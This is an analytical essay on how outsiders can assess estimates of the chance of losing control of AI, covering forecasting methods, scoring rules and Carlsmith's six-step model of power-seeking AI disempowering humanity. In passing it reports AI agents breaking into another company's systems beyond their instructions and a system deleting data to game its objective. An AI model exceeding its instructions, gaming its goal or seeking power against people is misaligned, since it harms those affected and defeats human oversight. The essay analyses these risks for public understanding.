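# Judging the risk of losing control of AI from outside the laboratories

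## The question, and why an outsider struggles to answer it

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The main worry is misaligned systems, which pursue aims that their developers or users did not intend. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* traces debates about superhuman AI to online forums of the 1990s, and for a long time they stayed mostly among specialists. Now voters, legislators and journalists have to judge how likely loss of control is. Nearly all of them are outsiders, with no access to the unpublished models, the records or the staff of the few companies that train the most capable systems.

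In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two of those companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X, which the L.A. Times quotes, he warned that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

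Mekelberg, a scholar of international relations, observed that the replies split between dread and dismissal. Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, dismissed the risk in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*. He called extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and compared its likelihood to that of aliens landing tomorrow. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, objected more carefully that these probability estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people meet, do not come from a validated model or method. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likened trading percentages to late-night talk in a student dormitory.

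A reader with no access has to respond to all this somehow, even if only by ignoring it. Mekelberg points out that a 10% chance of rain may be a reason to leave the umbrella at home, but a 10% chance of the end of humanity is a reason to stop and take stock. So it matters a good deal whether the 10% figure means anything and, if so, what it means.

### What the number is a probability of

The informal name for such figures is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. People often don't specify the event or the period. Hubinger specified both, but within days others misreported the period. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few lines later wrote of a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The Irish Times made the same mistake in the headline of *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The L.A.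 Times put "this decade" in the summary above an article that gave the correct period.

This slip roughly doubles the claim if the risk is the same every year, though a real risk need not be. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over ten years is a little over 1% a year, and about 4.4% between September 2026 and the end of 2030. A 10% chance by the end of 2030 becomes about 22% over ten years. Forecasts of a single event also differ by deadline. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills about a tenth of the world's population below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

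Then there is the event. At least five different ones circulate in the debate, and they differ enormously in how bad they are.

The mildest is an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision) that exceeds its instructions. This already happened in July 2026, when some 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI later traced the attack to its agents and moved to contain them, so the episode doesn't meet the second half of the definition of loss of control, that nobody has a clear way to regain it. The L.A. Times nevertheless writes of a sharp rise in "loss-of-control incidents" in 2026, and two sentences later discusses an AI that wipes out humanity as a means to an end, though it would take a great deal of argument to get from the first to the second.

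The second event is loss of control itself, which need not kill anybody. A program that copied itself from server to server faster than people could delete it would qualify, even if it did little harm. The third event is a catastrophe, which forecasting studies commonly define as the death of at least 10% of the world's population. It does not require loss of control, since a person could use an obedient AI system to make a biological weapon. The fourth event is extinction, the death of every human. The fifth is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any say over their future. An existential catastrophe covers both extinction and disempowerment that is similarly severe and permanent.

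If one event is a special case of another, it cannot be the more likely of the two. Everyone dying is a special case of at least a tenth of humanity dying. The Irish Times reports on a study of 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. They gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the population by the end of the century, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause human extinction by then. The first figure is more than five times the second.

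People who quote these figures often ignore the difference. *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026) has an imaginary salesman admit to "a 2 to 25 percent chance" of destroying the human race. Sam Altman of OpenAI once gave the 2% figure for extinction, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the 25% figure for things going "really, really badly", which is a much broader event. In the autumn of 2026, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a figure for a still broader event. He put "maybe 20%" on misaligned AI preventing his readers from going about life normally within a year, because they are dead or enslaved or because of collateral damage such as a major war (quoted in Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). Because the events differ, someone could consistently accept both Shlegeris's 20% for one year and Hubinger's 10% for ten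 years.

The oddest case is Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who debated Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have discarded every human body for a silicon substrate, yet his p(doom) for the same year is "literally zero". Many people would count the first event as doom, and by their definition his p(doom) would be at least 5%.

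The last thing to fix is the condition. Some people estimate the chance of catastrophe outright, others the chance *if* superhuman AI is built. Write B for "somebody builds superhuman AI by the deadline" and E for the catastrophe. If E can only happen by way of B, then

P(E) = P(B) × P(E given B).

A person who thinks B has a 50% chance, and that catastrophe would follow it one time in five, can truthfully answer 20% when asked about the risk if B happens and 10% when asked about the risk overall. The economists Growiec and Prettner, whose work the newsletter Faster, Please! describes, assume that transformative AI arrives, then ask how things go wrong, either because people hand over authority to gain efficiency or because the systems pursue goals at odds with human welfare. A low overall estimate may also already assume that someone will act to prevent catastrophe. A comment printed with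 an article by the political writer Richard Hanania argues that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or seriously curb the technology, so their optimism is no argument against curbing it.

### Frequencies, beliefs and scores

Even when the event, period and condition are fixed, a probability can be one of two things, the first of which is a frequency. If a 10% forecast of rain is sound, it rains on about one in ten of the days that get that forecast, and anyone can check this by counting the days. The risk of human extinction can't be checked this way. Humans have never gone extinct, but the same is true of any species still around to count, whether it was lucky or faced little danger.

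Or it can be a degree of belief, also called a subjective probability, which is a number for how strongly a person expects something, whatever the expectation is based on. Bets can make such a number more concrete. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten applied this idea to a prediction that AI had a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2027. The reader argued that anyone who believes this should accept a bet that gains $3,000 if AI reaches that level by then and loses $1,000 if it doesn't, because 0.25 × 3,000 equals 0.75 × 1,000. This method doesn't work for predictions of extinction, because the winner could not collect the money.

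Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, and Hubinger presents it as one with the words "I personally think". Such a belief can rest on excellent evidence or on none, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. This is much of what worries Narayanan and Kapoor, since people have learned to trust quantified risks because most of them do come from some grounded method. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and warned about the technology, seems comfortable giving a number without such a method. Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

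Degrees of belief are not beyond all checking, though. A forecaster who makes many of them builds up a record. If the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other figures, she is well calibrated. Calibration alone is a modest virtue, since someone who gives the average yearly chance of rain every single morning will have it and will be no use to anybody. Forecasters therefore also use scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

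score = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecast of 70%. If the event happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to state the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound impressive, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, a person who believes q and states p expects a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The logarithmic score, which grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, has the same property but is harsher on certainty. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinitely bad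 score.

Forecasts of extinction can be scored only if it doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody is left to score them. If one forecaster puts the risk for the coming decade at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and the decade passes safely, their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.0001, which are both excellent. The first gave survival a 90% chance and the second 99%, so the safe decade favours the second forecaster by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. If both kept repeating their forecasts, it would take 32 safe decades in a row to push the ratio past 20 to 1.

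As Harford tells it, the psychologist Philip Tetlock made expert forecasting accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline, and waiting. Waiting doesn't help when the event is the death of everyone, so the AI forecasting project that Harford describes, in which Tetlock takes part, also asks about smaller disasters, down to the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe these smaller disasters, which may carry some information about the larger ones, though it is hard to know how much.

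### The outsider's argument

The economist Scott Sumner has written an essay on how to assess p(doom) as an outsider. Hanania praised its "wise words" and focused on a 2022 survey chart in it. The experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 on that chart run from 0.1% to 100% and are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale, so roughly as many answers lie between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. Hanania also cited a December 2024 survey on "extinction or extreme disempowerment", which is a wider event, so the two surveys are not strictly comparable. A quarter of the researchers in that survey answered 1% or less, the median answer was 10%, and a quarter answered 25% or more. Hanania reasons that a layman can normally trust an expert consensus, but that in this case "the field can't agree on anything".

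A layman can't settle the question by splitting the difference between experts either. If their answers were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 100%, the median would be about 3% and the mean about 14%, so "what experts think" would depend on which statistic the layman chose.

Disagreement is only one of the outsider's troubles. The full argument has four premises:

1. There is no track record for events of this kind.
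2. Much of the relevant information is private.
3. The experts disagree.
4. The people who know most have interests at stake.

Each premise blocks a way people usually settle technical questions they cannot work out themselves. They look up how often the thing has happened, inspect the evidence or trust someone who has, follow the consensus, or, if there is none, ask whoever is closest to the matter. The last two methods conflict here. Hubinger's number sounds, in Shendruk's phrase, "like he knows something we don't". Perhaps he does, since a developer's staff work with models before the public sees them. But an outsider cannot tell whether such a figure rests on private evidence or on arguments anyone can read.

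Some critics attribute warnings about AI to self-interest. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity* that "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Cynics quoted in the L.A. Times say that the big companies want regulation that keeps new competitors out. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who disclaim any special knowledge of AI, notes that people read the same alarm from developers either as proof of danger or as a wish to slow down ruinous spending. Such motives are easy to allege, and people who play down the risk may have interests too. Some of the least worried industry leaders, who oppose what they see as unnecessary guardrails, have ties to the White House. Talking Points Memo shares much of the suspicion but still thinks that "they're just trying to scare us" comes too easily to people who already distrust the industry.

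If all four premises hold, an outsider has reason to distrust any particular number, including the very small ones, since Kaplan has no frequency table for AI takeovers any more than Hubinger does. Outsiders with similar doubts disagree about what to do next. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by The Irish Times, thinks that predictions vary so widely because everyone is clueless, and that they therefore reveal little about the world, though she suspects the superforecasters are closer to the truth. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Myerson (2026) also treats current predictions about AI's disruptive effects on society as no more than informed speculation, and he takes that as grounds for deliberate caution. According to another comment printed with Hanania's article, the exact figure hardly matters, because a 2% and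 a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy.

Any one of the premises could be false while the others are true. A method might exist that needs no track record, outside examiners might get to see some private information, and the disagreement might shrink once everyone answers the same question. What follows tests the premises in order.

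## Why no known method gives a well-founded probability

A missing track record would matter less if some other method could produce a sound probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) denies that one exists: "There's no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity." Two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor, make the fullest case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They repeated the argument in 2026 under the same title with the word "still" added.

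Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction. They don't mind such forecasts as an academic exercise, and they allow that private decision makers may find them helpful. But a government that restricts what people may do owes those people an explanation, and a number alone doesn't provide one. If a legislature stops companies from releasing their models openly because of a 10% risk, the companies can fairly ask where the 10% came from. Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify the number in only three ways: by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by appeal to her own judgement.

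### Past cases, theories and hunches

Most familiar risk figures are inductive. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Somebody has to choose the class, and no choice is ever clearly right. This hardly matters for car insurance, where two reasonable datasets might give figures that differ by perhaps 20%. It matters more in politics. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever done so. Tetlock suggested that a forecaster could still treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Each of these classes has past cases and so gives a frequency, but the frequencies differ.

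People have proposed reference classes for AI extinction too, including extinctions of animal species, upheavals like the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reject them all because none bears on what forecasters are most unsure about: whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. But they concede that this case differs from ordinary ones only in degree. Past cases may therefore carry a little information, so Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that it is too little to support a probability, which is harder than showing that there is none.

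A forecaster with a reliable theory does not need past cases of the event. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who announces that his chance of catching a suspect is exactly two thirds. He can calculate this because he knows that the man is hunting for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon, and he can predict everything else the man will do. The nearest real case is asteroid impact, where forecasters can use physics to estimate the risk of large impacts, which nobody has seen, from records of small ones. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as the brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Even if both assumptions were right, the estimate would not address whether people could keep control of such an AI.

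A reader commenting on the essay raises a further difficulty. An asteroid estimate leaves out human activity, so it gives the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. There is no similar baseline for AI. Without human activity there would be no AI, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions. Any theory of the risk would therefore also have to predict how hard people will try to avoid it.

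This leaves judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They deny that subjective probability is a third source of knowledge, because a forecaster's intuition has to draw on past cases or on some model of the world, even if she can't put it into words. If neither is much help, her intuition has little basis. They read the reasons that participants gave in a 2022 tournament on existential risk, where estimates differed by a factor of 100 or more, and found speculation of the kind anyone might come up with rather than quantitative models. Participants suggested that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand them over, that it might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold and wipe out humanity by accident, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Even a forecaster with a good model would have to allow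 for the chance that the model is wrong, and no model can provide that probability.

### Could a track record vouch for the forecaster?

Someone who can't explain her numbers might still earn trust by having been right before, but only on similar questions. If a person with a superb record on elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record would give nobody a reason to expect aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is about as different from anything forecasters have proved they can predict as an alien landing is from an election.

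Forecasts about 2100 also cannot be checked for decades. Researchers have tried to avoid the wait with reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. On questions about Covid-19 policy, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. But that result relies on the assumption that forecasters get closer to the truth by working harder and have no easier way to predict what the others will say. When there is little evidence to find and an earlier tournament has published its medians, forecasters can predict each other more easily by staying close to those medians.

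The remaining obstacle is rarity, which Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate with two forecasters, F and G. Both answer many questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both know every probability exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that she never goes below 1%, so she says 1% even when the true chance is one in a million. F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G by the logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion by the Brier score.

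To see where these come from, write ε for G's floor, here 0.01. The forecasts differ only on the fraction ε of questions whose true probability lies below the floor. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage works out at about ε²/4 by the logarithmic score, or one part in 40,000, and ε³/3 by the Brier score, or one part in three million. Luck moves each forecaster's score on a single question by far more than that. It averages out only with the square root of the number of questions, so the number required grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. With ε at 0.01, those are a hundred million and a trillion. (They leave out constant factors, which would raise the logarithmic figure to about two billion.)

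A detail of the set-up does most of the work here, namely that F and G forecast *different* events. Each has her own luck on the 99% of questions where she simply reports the truth, and all that luck drowns the small difference between them. Forecasters in a tournament usually answer the same questions. F and G would then give identical answers, and get identical scores, on everything above the floor. Only the long shots would separate them. By the logarithmic score F's average advantage is still about ε²/4, but the variance of the difference between their scores is now also only about ε²/4. A 95% chance corresponds to 1.645 standard deviations, so the number of questions needed is roughly

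N = 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 81,000 questions. Of the 108,000 needed with the logarithmic score, about 1,080 have a true probability below 1%. These probabilities average 0.5%, so five or six of the events would be expected to happen, while G's forecasts imply about eleven. Telling five or six from eleven with any confidence takes that many questions, and the formula is only approximate with so few events.

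So the requirement falls from a hundred million, or a trillion, to around 100,000 questions. That is still more than any real person has answered. A forecaster who answered ten a day would need almost thirty years.

Even this test is wasteful, because 99 of every 100 questions can't distinguish F from G. A test made up only of long shots could catch G with around 1,100 questions. A forecaster who overestimates more severely is easier still to catch. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen, though her forecasts implied only a 5% chance of that. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of such risks "simply empirically undetectable". The hard part is finding several hundred long shots that resemble AI extinction. A good record on unlikely coups and earthquakes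 is little evidence of accuracy about AI, just as a good record on elections is little evidence of accuracy about aliens. The case therefore rests nearly entirely on the missing reference class, and the scoring calculation adds less to it than readers might assume from its enormous numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring may add to this bias. The logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving an event zero probability if it then happens, so a forecaster who has only a vague range in mind does well to lean towards its upper end. Strictly, as they note, she does best to report the mean of her range, which can be far above the median. They leave aside the reasons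 for thinking that forecasters might underestimate the risk, partly because they find those reasons less persuasive but mainly because they think people who want restrictions must justify them. An outsider who wants to know how large the risk is has to consider both kinds of error, even though that rule may be fair in a debate about legislation.

### Multiplying the steps

Some people try to improve on a single hunch by breaking the catastrophe into steps, estimating the probability of each and multiplying. The best-known attempt is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Because power helps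 with almost any plan, such a system with the wrong objectives would have reason to seek power and to resist attempts to take it away. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but does not actively try to spread.

Carlsmith argues that six things have to be true for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and he gives each a probability on the assumption that the ones before it hold. Two years later, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked a group of superforecasters about the same six premises. Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

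| Premise, given those above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Product so far | Superforecasters, 2023 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
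| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith therefore arrived at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%, apparently without publishing which premises he had changed. Raising the two 40% figures to 57% would alone be enough to double the result. He called his original estimate "highly-unstable" and asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". He gave them mainly because a phrase like "significant risk" would have been even vaguer and given people less to disagree with.

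Only the multiplication in this method follows a rule, because all six inputs are subjective probabilities. The method does help show where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, giving them a combined probability of 42% against his 21%. They were less worried than he was that power-seeking systems would do great damage and that no one could then stop them. They also gave only 40% to the last premise, which is about how bad it would be if such systems took over. Carlsmith regards that as largely a question of ethics, so he is not inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

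The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median was 1% when they directly estimated the probability of all six together. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, so part of the gap may be a statistical accident. The gap also fits the multiple-stage fallacy, a name for the ways a long chain of steps can make an estimate too low. For instance, people may avoid extreme numbers. Six steps at 99% each give 94%, but a forecaster who thinks 99% sounds rash and writes 90% every time ends up at 53%. People may also forget that each step assumes the earlier ones. An estimate of the fifth premise should assume that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and a world where that has happened is probably much worse at controlling AI than one where nothing has gone wrong.

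In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith accepted that this is a real concern but pointed to the opposite danger, that someone who never splits the claim into parts may overlook how many things have to go wrong. He added an appendix that recasts the argument with fewer premises, but acknowledged that this version does not address the possibility that the conclusion is true even if some premises are false.

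### The mean, the median and the missing route

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Bates started from the fact that people disagree widely about each step. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject for their own probabilities for Carlsmith's steps, this time assuming that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, not far from the 23.2% that the same people gave when asked directly. Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiply the answers, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. The geometric mean of all the results (the average found by multiplying them and taking a root) was 1.6%, while the ordinary mean was still around 15%.

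How can the same answers give both 1.6% and 15%? Suppose that a catastrophe takes two steps, and that for each step a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the chance is 90% or 10%. There are four equally likely combinations:

- 90% × 90% = 81%
- 90% × 10% = 9%
- 10% × 90% = 9%
- 10% × 10% = 1%

The median and geometric mean are both 9%, but the ordinary mean is 25%. One low probability anywhere in the chain makes the product low, however high the others are, because no probability exceeds 100%. So most of the results are low, and a few very high ones raise the mean.

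The mean is the right figure for betting or insurance. If 400 planets were in this position, 100 for each combination, about 81 + 9 + 9 + 1 = 100 of them would suffer a catastrophe. That is a quarter, and an insurer who had charged premiums for a 9% risk would be ruined. Bates partly concedes this, allowing that people could argue about whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. The essay's advice is more useful. If the risk is probably tiny but possibly enormous, finding out which matters a great deal, and a plan designed for a middling risk may suit neither case.

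All this assumes that the steps are independent, so that learning the chance of one reveals nothing about the chance of the other. Suppose instead that both depend on the same unknown fact, such as how capable the systems turn out to be, so that the two chances are either both 90% or both 10%. Their product is then either 81% or 1%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%. The forecaster could have reached 41% by multiplying, but only if she had noticed that once the first step has happened, both chances are very probably 90%, which makes the chance of the second 82% rather than 50%. If one chance is 90% whenever the other is 10%, the mean drops to 9%. Bates admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" to such correlations. The simulation also combines one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of containment, so it loses any connection between the two in each person's thinking.

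A model can also leave out routes to catastrophe or safeguards against it. If the two-step example misses a second, independent route with a 10% chance, the true total is 1 − 0.75 × 0.9 = 32.5%. If it misses a safeguard that would also have to fail, the true total is below 25%. Bates assumes that only one AGI matters, but a later one might escape even if the first is contained. With ten systems and an independent 2% chance of escape for each, the chance that at least one escapes is about 18%. Carlsmith says there are many other ways to worry about AI, so his 5% was not meant to cover them all.

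The simulation also provides no grounds for the opinions it starts from. Bates acknowledges this, saying that the 1.6% describes what a community of people interested in AI believes, after accounting for their disagreement.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the individual steps have better support, because each has precedents. AI already outplays people at chess and Go. Existing systems have pursued the wrong aims, including one that was trained to sort data quickly and deleted the data because that was quickest. More capable species, above all humans, have driven less capable ones to extinction. On this approach, one estimates the probability of each step from its precedents, then multiplies the probabilities.

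If this worked, it would make the probabilities well-founded, because it would supply the inductive basis that Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing. I doubt that it supplies that basis.

A system that deletes its data shows that misalignment happens, but not how often it would still happen, after years of effort to prevent it, in systems able to seize power. Extinctions are an even weaker precedent. Carlsmith, who is far more worried than Narayanan and Kapoor, calls the comparison with other species suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to them, and humans have considerable influence over how AI develops, which chimpanzees never had over human evolution. Because these precedents are so loose, careful people can defend very different probabilities for the same step. For the fifth premise, Carlsmith gave 40% and the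 superforecasters gave 5%.

### Deciding without a sound number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if nobody can produce a well-founded probability, governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Much of the criticism concerns whether the lack of such a probability is a reason to reject restrictions.

Doing nothing is also a gamble. Carlsmith observes that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. For example, a safety rule that costs $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 trillion disaster is worth its price if the chance of the disaster is above 0.01%. A legislator who votes against the rule because of its cost is betting that the chance is lower, and one who votes for it is betting that the chance is higher, whether or not either has thought of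 a number.

Narayanan and Kapoor make such bets themselves. They write that restrictive policies are "likely to increase x-risk", and a reader commenting on their essay asks how they can be confident of that if forecasts of this risk are so unreliable. They also mention Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They think that is about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist, which suggests they have at least a rough idea of a sensible figure. These examples show that people have to guess even without a well-founded number, though often they need only guess whether the risk is above or below some threshold.

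In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may safely ignore it. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. In 1986 engineers at the supplier Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets fail. Under pressure from NASA officials, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and told NASA to go ahead, and seven people died. NASA's managers claimed to aim for a risk of one in 100,000 per launch, while NASA's own engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

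A single flight has no obvious counterpart here. It could be a year, a new model, or the whole development of AI. But Price could be wrong by several powers of ten and still conclude that the burden of proof lies with those who want to dismiss the risk. This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If no method can justify a probability of 10%, no method can justify one in ten million either, and Price's rule requires a figure about that low before anyone dismisses the risk.

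Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden lies with whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different decisions. Price asks when people may stop paying attention to a risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor ask when a government may stop a company from doing something. One can consistently hold that governments should fund research and watch developers closely but don't yet have grounds for a ban. Price's rule doesn't settle how much to spend, and without some limit it would apply to any disaster anyone can imagine, including an alien invasion. His limit is to listen to the experts, several of whom are alarmed about AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone has expertise on this question. The rule is about how to act on a probability and doesn't make any estimate more accurate.

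Tokson also argues that an expert's guess is information even if nobody can calculate the risk. Governments have acted on rough estimates for pandemics, climate change and genetic modification, though he admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these. He is right about the guesses only if the experts would have guessed differently had the risk been different. If people join the field because they already fear AI, they would report much the same fear either way. Even so, a guess rarely deserves no weight at all, as Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters shows. Their written arguments hardly moved him, and he doubted their record on long-range questions. But he reasoned that higher numbers from them would have raised his own estimate, so lower ones had to reduce it at least somewhat. Tokson is therefore right to a small extent, because a guess can adjust an estimate that someone already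 has, but it can't provide a well-founded initial estimate.

Tokson recommends making the decision itself by "maximin", which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad. This requires no probabilities beyond a judgement that the catastrophe is more than a trivial possibility. It works well if only one of the options could end in disaster. But Bates mentions a scenario in which people slow AI research out of caution and a pandemic then wipes out all life because there was no AI to develop a cure. If both acting and not acting could lead to extinction, maximin gives no way to choose between them, and the decision again depends on judging which is more likely to do so.

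In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would like people to give more than one number for a risk. He imagines someone who has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Going by those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But she knows of a star on only one of the six sides, so her "belief" in a star, in the technical sense, is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility measures her ignorance.

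To apply this method to AI, an expert would state how certain she is of catastrophe (C), how certain she is of no catastrophe (N), and how much she doesn't know, with the three adding up to one. Her probability is then C ÷ (C + N), which leaves out how much she doesn't know. An expert with C at 0.25 and N at 0.75 gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with C at 0.001 and N at 0.003, although she professes almost complete ignorance. Lohn shows that two groups with probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference, could in principle have had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it. He doesn't claim that they did, and the reasons they gave suggest otherwise.

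He also concedes that belief and plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and the results depend heavily on how an analyst combines them. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and the remainder is ignorance, their combined belief is 32%. If the remainder is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. So this method doesn't produce a well-founded probability either. But an outsider can, without using any of the mathematics, ask anyone who offers a p(doom) Lohn's two extra questions: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

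## How other fields estimate rare catastrophes

People in other fields had to estimate the probability of unprecedented disasters long before anyone asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and some of their estimates are now old enough to compare with what happened. The fields differ a lot in how much evidence they start from, and people who study asteroids have some of the best.

### Asteroids

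Astronomers estimate how often large impacts happen by working out how much rarer impacts become as the rocks get bigger, then extending the trend. To use made-up round numbers, if rocks of a certain width arrive once a year, and rocks ten times as wide arrive 200 times less often, then rocks a thousand times as wide should arrive about once in 200 × 200 × 200 = 8 million years. If the true factor is 300, the answer is 27 million years. A 50% error in the factor therefore becomes a more than threefold error in the estimate for the largest rocks, which is still small next to the disagreements over AI risk.

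*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for a large asteroid impact. Nobody can check that figure directly, but a method that predicts large impacts also predicts small ones, and if the small ones occur at a different rate than predicted, the method is flawed. Extending the trend from small impacts to large ones makes sense because the same process, rocks colliding and moving under gravity, causes impacts of every size. Publishing a forecast also doesn't change the paths of asteroids.

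### Nuclear reactors

Reactor engineers most fear a core melt, in which the fuel overheats, melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity. By 1975 commercial reactors of the main American types had run for about 200 reactor-years without one (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That record is consistent with any risk from zero up to about 1 in 67 per reactor-year, because even at 1 in 67 there would be a 5% chance of 200 reactor-years without a melt.

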